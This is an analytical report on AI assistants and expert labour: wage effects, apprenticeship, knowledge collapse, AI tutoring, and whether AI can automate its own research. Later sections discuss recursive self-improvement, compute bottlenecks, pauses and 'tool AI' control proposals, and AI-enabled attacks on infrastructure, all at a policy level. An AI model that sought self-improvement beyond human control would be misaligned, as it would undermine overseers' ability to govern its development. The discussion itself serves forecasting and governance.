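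### How much expert work people want

The experts' large gains also depend on demand. In the model, every solved problem is worth 1, however many are solved. With AI that solves 80 percent of problems, people and the agents they support solve about nine times as many problems as people did before, even without counting the agents that work alone.

If the whole economy produces nine times as much of everything, its output may be worth nine times as much. This is less likely for a single profession, because few people want nine times as many wills or tax returns. If clients kept spending the same total on a service, its price would fall to about a ninth. The best expert's 10 units would then be worth about 1.1, less than the 1.94 that expert earned before AI. Experts are more likely to gain where lower prices bring in many new customers, as they might in software or medical advice.

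People can also change what they learn, whereas the model holds their knowledge fixed. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, uses LinkedIn profiles to build a model in which young people choose occupations partly for what they will learn there. When automation makes one career less attractive, fewer people enter it, which limits how far its relative pay falls. Similarly, higher pay for top experts should lead more people to acquire their knowledge, which would limit the experts' gains, but only slowly if that knowledge takes decades to acquire.

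### Easy tasks and hard tasks

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson argue that a machine's effect on pay in a job depends on whether it takes over the tasks that most people could do or those that require training.

Their main example compares two kinds of clerk over about 40 years. Software took over filing and simple arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them with difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do what remained, so the clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their number fell by 32 percent. Software and scanners took over the hard part of inventory clerks' work, which was pricing and tracking. Almost anyone could then do the job, and employment rose by 175 percent while wages fell by 13 percent.

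Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measure the expertise a task requires by how specialised the words in its description are. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, its wages rose by 18 percent. Specialised words are only a rough sign of difficulty. The data also predate language models, which can automate tasks that older software could not.

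An assistant that makes expert knowledge available to everyone can reduce the premium that experts earn for it. Autor and Thompson think this could happen to doctors. If AI can diagnose complex conditions and the rules allow it, nurse practitioners could do more of what only doctors do now. Doctors' pay might fall, nurse practitioners' pay might rise, and patients in rural areas could get better care. Similarly, in Cunningham's bakery example, the best baker's profit disappeared once everyone knew the recipe.

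This is compatible with the large gains for experts in Ide and Talamàs's model, because the two accounts concern different experts. A doctor whose main advantage is diagnosis is like the person in the model whose knowledge matches the AI's, who always loses. A specialist who can resolve cases that the AI cannot is above that level and may gain. Most experts probably do some work of each kind, so their pay will depend on how much of it comes from knowledge that the assistants share.

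Firms may also save on ordinary workers' pay. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a related model in which AI takes over from the experts who answer workers' questions, and somebody has to check its answers. Firms in the model respond by hiring less knowledgeable workers at lower wages, because the AI can make up for what they don't know. AI advice could therefore help a beginner do a job better and still lower the pay for that job.

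### Pay so far

US pay data offer tentative evidence that AI favours experienced workers over beginners. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis by Davis, compares wage growth since late 2022 across 205 occupations. Overall, wages grew no faster or slower in occupations that AI could affect more. But the result depended on an occupation's experience premium, which is how much more its experienced workers earn than its beginners. This premium is less than 10 percent for fast-food cooks and more than 100 percent for lawyers.

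In occupations where experienced workers earned no more than beginners, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI was associated with 0.28 percentage points lower wage growth. In occupations with some of the highest premiums for experience, the same increase was associated with 0.2 points higher growth. Davis explains this with Autor and Thompson's framework, in which textbook knowledge is the expert part of a beginner's job but the easy part of an experienced worker's. These differences are small compared with the overall rise in wage growth, which was about 2.2 points higher than before the pandemic. They are also correlations, so other changes in the same occupations could be responsible.

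In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) find a much larger effect. They measure how much people in each occupation use Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points lower in the occupations that used Claude most than in the others. The effect was largest for the lowest earners and not significant for the highest.

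However, only 11 of the study's 321 occupations counted as heavily exposed, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), relaying a CNBC report. A few unusual occupations could therefore produce the whole result. The economist Ben Zipperer adds that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other workers, so part of the gap could come from higher pay elsewhere. Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected wages in any industry or group. The Apollo and Dallas studies differ on the average effect, but in both, the better-placed workers fared better, as we would expect if AI were becoming more autonomous.

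Other studies find that firms adjust employment before pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) finds this in American payroll records, where the employment losses fall on young workers. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) finds that Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 later hired fewer people but did not change wages. Stable wages are therefore weak evidence that AI has not affected the value of people's skills. Korinek and colleagues note that employers typically reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, while the pay of new hires responds quickly.

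In one small market, buyers pay directly for knowledge that AI lacks. The company micro1 recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that they earn on average 15 to 25 percent more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium is 35 to 50 percent for the hardest tasks and scarcest qualifications, and close to zero for common tasks. These figures come from a single company, and its customers want human expertise in order to build it into AI, so the professionals may be earning the premium by teaching AI the skills that make them scarce.

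### Wages in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In a paper published by the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues model wages for the whole economy instead of a single profession. They separate workers in cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, from all others. The table compares wages in 2030 with what they would have been without AI.

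| Scenario | Cognitive occupations | Other occupations | Average wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +0.4% | +1.1% | +0.7% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | −0.3% | +5.9% | +2.1% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | −11.5% | +33.6% | +9.7% | 45.2% |

In this case, electricians and builders gain rather than top lawyers, because physical work becomes the limit on output. Ide and Talamàs leave physical work out of their model, so they cannot compare experts with electricians.

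Korinek and colleagues cannot compare experts with other office workers, because everyone in a group earns the same wage in their model. An average fall of 11.5 percent could hide large gains at the top. If all cognitive workers started with equal pay and AI doubled it for a tenth of them, the other nine-tenths would have to lose about 24 percent of their pay for the average to fall by 11.5 percent.

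In the extreme scenario, unemployment offsets most of the rise in the average wage. Total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while GDP is 32 percent higher, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent better off. They add that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

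The wage results also depend on how readily investors supply more capital. If higher returns attract little extra capital, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return, the average wage is 30.1 percent higher.

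## Whether people would keep learning and adding knowledge

If assistants do most existing work and people make the discoveries, long-run progress depends on how many people learn enough to reach the frontier of their fields. A lawyer, for example, learns to spot a weak contract by drafting hundreds of ordinary ones while a senior colleague corrects them, and ordinary drafting is the kind of work an assistant would take over.

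Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) explains why employers might let expertise decline. A junior analyst who writes a memo with AI produces much the same memo as one who struggles through it alone, so the employer notices only that the first was faster. But the struggle teaches the analyst to recognise a flawed argument ten years later. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now and runs short of senior staff in about 15 years. It may plan to recruit them from competitors, but there will be nobody to recruit if the competitors have also stopped hiring juniors.

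Firms would still need people who can judge when the AI is wrong. Brookings describes an experiment in which management consultants' performance fell by about 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task it could not solve, because they accepted its confident wrong answers.

### Learning beside an expert

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models how experts pass on tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that people cannot fully write down. In the model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each expert runs a project with N routine tasks. Machines do I of them and novices do the rest, so each expert employs N − I novices. A novice becomes as skilled as the expert they worked for.

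There are as many novices as experts. If each project needs 1.7 novices on average, the best 59 percent of experts train the whole next generation, and the others train nobody. Average skill therefore rises, and in the long run output grows each period by a factor of

(N − I)^θ

where θ measures how far the best experts stand above the rest.

If machines take over another 0.5 tasks in every project, output rises at once, because machines do these tasks better than novices and because the novices they replace can work on projects run by other experts. No novice loses a job. But each expert who runs a project now trains 1.2 novices instead of 1.7, so the best 83 percent of experts share the training and more novices learn from weaker experts. With Ide's illustrative values, growth falls from about 30 percent per period to about 10 percent.

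| Periods after the change | Output compared with no extra automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | −16% |

If novices become mentors after ten years, society is better off for about 30 years and worse off after that. If they take longer to become mentors, the reversal comes later.

The outcome depends on which tasks machines take over. Some tasks, such as reformatting documents overnight, teach a novice nothing. Automating these raises output without harming the next generation, and may help it by freeing the expert's time. Automating tasks that teach novices something slows growth if it reduces the total number of novices who work with the best experts. That number may fall or rise, because an expert who needs fewer novices per project may be able to run more projects.

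Suppose a law partner has 40 hours a week for supervision and each junior needs five. With four juniors on every case, the partner can run two cases and train eight people. If two assistants replace two of the juniors on each case, and each assistant needs an hour of supervision, a case takes 12 hours. The partner can then run 3.3 cases but trains only 6.7 people. Even if the assistants needed no supervision, the partner would train only eight people, the same as before. The partner could train more than eight if smaller teams saved time in some other way, such as by needing less coordination.

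New technology can also create work for juniors, and in the model this speeds up growth. Spreadsheets took over arithmetic from clerks but gave junior analysts data to clean and formulas to check.

Growth in the basic model comes entirely from spreading the skills of the best experts. It can continue forever only because there is always someone better than the average expert to learn from. Ide shows that the same logic holds if skills start out limited and people keep having new ideas, as long as exceptionally good ideas are common enough. Nobody can check that assumption directly, so it is much more certain that growth would slow than by how much.

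Novices often pay for their training by working long hours for little money, as medical residents and junior bankers do. In Ide's model this works until the wage reaches zero. A novice without savings cannot offer a top expert more than free labour, and no bank will lend against judgement the novice has yet to acquire. Automation makes free labour less valuable, so the best experts hire fewer novices, even where the training would be worth more than the machine saves. With the values above, and ignoring the cost of the machines, the total income of all generations, discounted at about 4 percent a year, falls by 17.5 percent.

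Firms that pay for training risk losing the people they train, so in a model by Garicano and Rayo that Ide cites, employers pass on their knowledge slowly. AI shortens the time in which a junior is useful, so employers have less reason to train one. But it can also make expertise more valuable, which gives juniors a reason to stay and finish their training. Apprenticeships are therefore most likely to survive where assistants greatly increase the pay of top experts. Where apprenticeships are at risk, Ide suggests that governments could subsidise junior jobs with good mentors or support training similar to medical residencies.

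### Fewer first jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million American employees through monthly payroll records up to June 2026. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025 this gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

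Employment of young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help them work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Young workers' employment growth differs by 18 percentage points between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. The difference falls to 9 points once they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or graduates may do the work that AI affects most.

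*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) finds a similar decline in public data. In exposed industries, young workers' employment fell by about 16 percent relative to that of older workers and other industries. The same measure fell by about 15 percent around the 2001 recession and 18 percent around the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI. But in those years older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs, which did not clearly happen this time. The recent decline is also outside the usual range for periods without a downturn.

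Other evidence is mixed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A general hiring slowdown hurts young people most because they are looking for their first jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations, using data on 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Ide reports their finding that junior employment fell by 9 percent at firms that adopted generative AI relative to those that did not, while senior employment was unaffected. But a Danish study cited by Meng and Chen found no early-career decline linked to adoption.

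None of these studies measures what young workers learn. In Ide's model, growth can slow even if every beginner has a job. Nobody has yet tracked whether AI is moving beginners to weaker mentors, but evidence from other settings suggests that such a move would matter. Economists who graduated in weak job markets started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards. At one large American company, young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

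### When good advice discourages learning

People also learn from strangers, such as a programmer who works out the cause of a rare bug and posts the solution online. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, examine what happens to this shared knowledge when AI gives everyone accurate personal advice.

In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who make an effort to learn gain knowledge of their own case and, as a by-product, add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. General knowledge gradually goes out of date, so people have to keep renewing it. AI advises only on the particular case. The better its advice, the less people gain from their own effort, so they make less effort and ignore the loss to everyone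 else.

At first, people make better decisions with less work. Later, general knowledge shrinks, which makes knowledge of a particular case less useful and further reduces the reward for learning. Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to that reward.

If general knowledge is already low and then halves, maintaining the rest takes only a quarter as much effort, because there is less to go out of date. The reward for effort also falls, by about 29 percent. If the elasticity of effort is 2, meaning that effort falls by about 2 percent for each 1 percent fall in the reward, effort halves, which is still more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

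If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can disappear entirely when society starts with too little of it. At that elasticity, it disappears regardless of the starting amount once AI's advice passes a certain accuracy. If the elasticity is below 4, better advice reduces general knowledge but does not eliminate it.

With an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent fall in the reward would reduce effort by about a third, which is a very strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the actual elasticity. The MIT Stone Center's short summary of their work, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), notes that in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode shared knowledge but not eliminate it.

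Complete collapse also requires that personal advice is useless without general knowledge, and that people cannot learn about their own case without adding to general knowledge. If this by-product of learning grows only half as fast as effort in percentage terms, the dividing line rises from 4 to 8. The model's least realistic assumption is that nobody earns anything by adding to general knowledge, since universities and companies employ researchers to do that. The model therefore describes informal sharing among programmers, doctors or investors better than organised science.

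The basic model assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. If it adds some, knowledge settles at a low level instead of disappearing. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, AI can add knowledge in work such as formal proofs, because a computer can check the results. Knowledge is at greater risk in fields without such checks, where the assistant scenario is also most plausible.

Pooling knowledge more widely always helps in this model. Each person's effort benefits more people, which gives everyone more general knowledge and therefore more reason to learn. AI advice can then be more accurate before it causes knowledge to collapse. But the gains diminish quickly. When the pool is large, expanding it from 10,000 people to 100,000 helps about as much as expanding it from 100,000 to a million.

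Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a rule that would deliberately make AI advice less accurate, because in their model moderately accurate advice is better in the long run than very accurate advice. But a doctor would find it hard to justify giving a patient worse advice today for the sake of future medicine. Improving how people share what they learn looks more practical.

There is some evidence that people are already using and contributing to shared knowledge less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI for help. Another study found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The fall in total activity on Stack Overflow could mean that people stopped asking questions that somebody had already answered, in which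 case little is lost. It could also mean that programmers now solve new problems privately with an assistant and never publish the solutions, which would be worse.

### Learning with an AI tutor

AI could also make learning easier. A tutor for every student might shorten the long training that the burden of knowledge requires, and so increase the supply of experts. Trials so far offer limited support for this.

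*Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (Gao 2025) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics classes. Students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without it, but 17 percent worse on an exam where nobody had it. A third group used a version that did not give solutions directly. They did 127 percent better than the students without AI on the practice problems, and about as well as them on the exam. The researchers had also given this version the correct solutions, while ordinary GPT-4 made mistakes on about half the problems.

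In Lehmann and colleagues' laboratory study of a Python course, students with access to GPT covered more topics but understood each one less well. When they could copy and paste its answers, 42 percent of their requests for a solution came before they had tried the problem. They were also more likely to overestimate their ability.

The Brookings essay, by a university professor, accepts that AI could be an excellent tutor but doubts that many people will use it as one, because students ask for the solution and would switch to a competitor if a chatbot offered a hint instead. Schools can partly counter this with exams that students take without AI, which Gao finds would encourage them to learn more. The trials were in school mathematics and beginners' programming, which are a long way from research, so they do not show whether AI could help a doctoral student learn which problems are worth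 years of work.

### Rewards for going further than the assistant

Higher pay for the best experts should attract people to the frontier. Gao's model helps explain who would respond. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and AI solves those up to difficulty d with probability p but none beyond it. Students choose how far to learn and can then solve every problem up to that level. Below d, extra knowledge is useful only when the AI gets something wrong, so each step is worth 1 − p, compared with 1 beyond d.

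Suppose AI solves the easier half of all problems 80 percent of the time. Learning up to level a costs a²/(2t), where t is a student's aptitude, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across students. The table shows what students would choose, including a case in which problems too hard for the AI pay 50 percent more.

| Case | Students who pass the AI's level | Level they reach | Level the others reach |
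|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| AI, same pay | 17% | 0.83 to 1 | below 0.17 |
| AI, 50% higher pay beyond its reach | 41% | 0.88 to 1 | below 0.12 |

With AI and unchanged pay, the most able students learn as much as before. Those who would have ended up slightly better than the AI give up early, because the AI already handles most of what they would have learned. If pay is higher, many of them keep studying and learn more than they would have without AI. Ten percent of students reach a level of 0.9 without AI, 10 percent with AI at the same pay, and 40 percent with AI and higher pay. In this example, the assistant scenario would produce more frontier experts, but most students would know very little.

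The example makes learning enough to surpass the assistant look easier than it would be, because its students choose their final level in one step. Real researchers spend years below the assistant's level, when an employer can get the same work from the assistant more cheaply. High pay at the end of training will attract people only if they can afford those years and find an expert to learn from.

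## Whether AI could stay below researchers for long

Years of training beyond the assistants' level are worthwhile only if AI is still behind the best researchers when the training ends. AI might catch up by then, because the assistants could help build an AI that also does research.

### How assistants could end the scenario

Much of the work of building an AI model is engineering, such as writing training code, cleaning data, running experiments and fixing what breaks. An assistant with most professional skills could do a lot of this, which would let an AI company's researchers test more ideas and produce a better model sooner. That model would be better at engineering and could speed up work on the next one. After enough rounds, a model might also be able to choose the research questions and design the experiments, and AI would no longer be limited to assisting researchers.

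In "A Medium Scenario", the loop in which AI helps improve AI stalls because each gain in intelligence takes so much computing power. The loop could also stall if AI research needs more experiments than anyone can run, or if AI becomes good at engineering but never develops research taste.

### How much of the engineering AI does

AI can almost certainly do much of the engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude wrote four-fifths of Anthropic's code in June 2026. By September its share was over 90 percent, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. But this share is a poor measure of the code's value, because when code takes little effort to produce, people ask for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves. The figure also leaves out the work of deciding what to build.

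Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic calculated it by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

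By August, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude graded its own contribution, so the 26 percent could be too high. It is also a share of tasks rather than of progress, and if people still lead the few tasks that determine what the next model can do, those tasks could limit how fast everything else advances. The rapid rise since February is more convincing than the figure itself, because a constant bias in the grading could not produce it.

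### Whether faster engineering leads to better AI

The next step in the argument is that faster engineering makes the models improve faster. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining this and found that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

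The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

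*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping if the doubling is real. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be about two to three times faster for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings Cotra's estimate for labour to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

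These figures support the argument that assistants can speed up AI research, at least at one company, but we cannot tell from them whether the models are learning to do the parts of research that people still lead.

### Designing experiments and choosing problems

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can decide which experiments to run, using eight open-ended AI research tasks such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI or human expert taking the test described each experiment in words, and a coding agent ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use one advanced AI chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the AI with the best expert attempt.

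Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, reaching the same score with less than half the computing time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and the result covers only seven tasks because the model refused one. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary.

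TasteVal gives the AI a problem and a quick, reliable score, whereas researchers usually have to find both themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models also judged results less carefully than the best experts did. Those experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

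The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 15 months, which is much slower than the improvement in efficiency and shows no sign of accelerating. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens the evidence for a ceiling on AI. The tasks may have been too short for anyone to invent something.

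There is less evidence about how well AI chooses research problems. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult moments taken from real research sessions. Claude's choice held up against the researcher's in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a problem to spend a year on.

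Anthropic has also built a test called TASTE, in which AI compares proposals for AI safety research. In each of its 92 comparisons, the correct answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with these answers only about 77 percent of the time. A high score would show that an AI shares experts' preferences, but not that the projects it prefers would succeed. An AI trained on such preferences would have the same weakness as the chatbots that learned from human raters.

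### Whether computing power would stop the loop

Inference Magazine argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the programme about five times faster. Because running an AI researcher uses computing power that could have gone to experiments, the magazine concludes that a company should run none until their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. On this view, AI would contribute little to AI research while it remained below that level.

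This claim is too strong. In TasteVal, the AI agents cost roughly $180 per run and the chip about $100. If the experiments had needed 1,000 chips instead of one, the agents would have added less than 0.2 percent to the cost of the chips. The best human researchers are also scarce, so less skilled people design most of a company's experiments. An AI that only matched the best researchers could still improve many of those experiments.

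Epoch AI makes the argument more carefully. If researchers and experiments are complements, adding AI researchers helps only until experiments become the bottleneck, and further progress then has to wait for more chips. Epoch AI borrows an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, it argues, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. With the same elasticity, and if researchers and experiments mattered equally at the start, the formula for free tasks given earlier implies that unlimited researchers with no extra experiments could make research only about five times faster.

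The evidence for 0.7 is weak, as Epoch AI admits, because a factory is very different from an AI company. The result again depends heavily on the elasticity. Unlimited researchers would make research about five times faster at 0.7, but about 500 times faster at 0.9. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research and could not rule out a value of one or more, which would remove the limit on how much faster research could get.

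In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that the two are substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in a version that accounts for the growing size of the best models. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest models, a tenfold increase in model size means that the same chips can run only a tenth as many experiments. Nobody knows how closely the size of useful experiments has to follow the size of the largest models.

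Anthropic's recent experience does not show which elasticity is right either. If its researchers really do twelve times as much work, algorithms would improve about 2.5 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.7 and about 3.5 times as fast with an elasticity of one. Cotra's estimate of two to three times is slightly closer to the lower figure, but all these numbers are too rough to rule out either elasticity.

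Good ideas might also run out too quickly for the loop to continue. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, each round of improvement lets the same chips run more than twice as many AI researchers, and progress speeds up. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9 doublings, but they come from limited data.

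These estimates matter most if AI can do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between progress that makes AI's work cheaper and progress that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. In the strict version of the assistant scenario, AI's work gets cheaper but people always keep the same tasks. If these are a fifth of all research tasks, every task is equally important and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, unlimited assistants could raise the output of research labour 25-fold, because people would spend all their time on that fifth. With no extra experiments and Epoch AI's elasticity of 0.7, AI research as a whole would go about three times as fast.

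That would be a one-time gain, not an explosion, but it could still end the scenario early, even if the assistants themselves never became better researchers. If people would have needed 15 years to work out how to build an AI that does research, they would now need five.

The loop might not continue without more people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures AI's ability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. According to Jaffe and Sherburn's summary, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent for algorithmic progress to sustain itself, but the actual figure appears to be about 9 percent. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that improving taste could make up the difference, but mainly in a company where AI does everything. If a third of research spending still went to people, the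 loop would sustain itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in AI. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders typically overestimated the amount. These findings fit poorly with the claim that better AI requires steeply rising amounts of computing power. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The computing power needed to find better algorithms may therefore limit progress more than the computing power needed to train the next model.

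### Forecasts

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", published much shorter timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the assistant scenario would last a year or two at most.

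The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for it and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The views behind the 2027 and 2040 dates are closer than the dates themselves. Erdil's 2040 median is for full automation, which includes physical work, and AI could overtake researchers many years before that. The assistant scenario therefore need not last until 2040 even if Erdil's median is right. The clearest disagreement is about the next two years, where Erdil's 20 percent is well below the AI Futures Project's range even though it allows an extra year.

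Evidence such as TasteVal can move these forecasts a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, with settings from August 2026, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI will get better at choosing problems as quickly as it has at designing experiments, which nobody has measured.

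### Stopping at tools

If this stage would not last on its own, companies or governments could try to prolong it. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on AI policy, proposes that people build AI tools but stop short of autonomous general systems. Its chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines such a tool as AI that supports human decisions and remains under guaranteed control. These tools can include general AI about as capable as an average person. Full AGI, by contrast, can do roughly all intellectual work by itself, at or above expert level.

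The proposal would rule out some of the assistants in this scenario, which do whole jobs without supervision. It would therefore give up some of the economic gains as well as AI research, since AI that can only advise adds much less to output in Ide and Talamàs's model than autonomous AI does. Supporters could reply that keeping control is worth these losses.

A line between tools and agents would also be hard to enforce. In TasteVal, language models ran research projects for up to five days inside fairly simple software that passed on their instructions and returned the results. Anyone with a capable model could write similar software. A rule would therefore have to cover how people use models, or keep the models well below the level needed to do research.

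Competition is another obstacle, because a company or country that stops alone may fall behind. Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and The Decoder reports that the company wants such a pause to be verifiable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became better researchers.

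Government limits on chips would do more to hold AI at the assistant stage if experiments are the bottleneck. If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, a company with a fixed number of chips could keep improving its models. The effectiveness of these limits therefore also depends on the elasticity that Epoch AI could only guess at.

Anthropic took a small step of this kind on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This interrupts the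 loop more directly, but two weeks is short compared with the months between models.

### Dangers that do not wait for research ability

Even if people could hold AI at this stage, some serious dangers would remain. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. People have to improve nearly every part of a complicated system to make it more productive, but an attacker may need to break only one part to stop it working. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

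Suppose a payment network depends on 100 parts, and an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking into each. The network then has about a 90 percent chance of surviving. If AI raises the attacker's chance to one in 100 for each part, the network's chance of surviving falls to about 37 percent. The attacker needs only the time and skill to try known methods on every part, not a new discovery. Defenders can use the same assistants to find and repair weaknesses, but they have to repair all the important ones.

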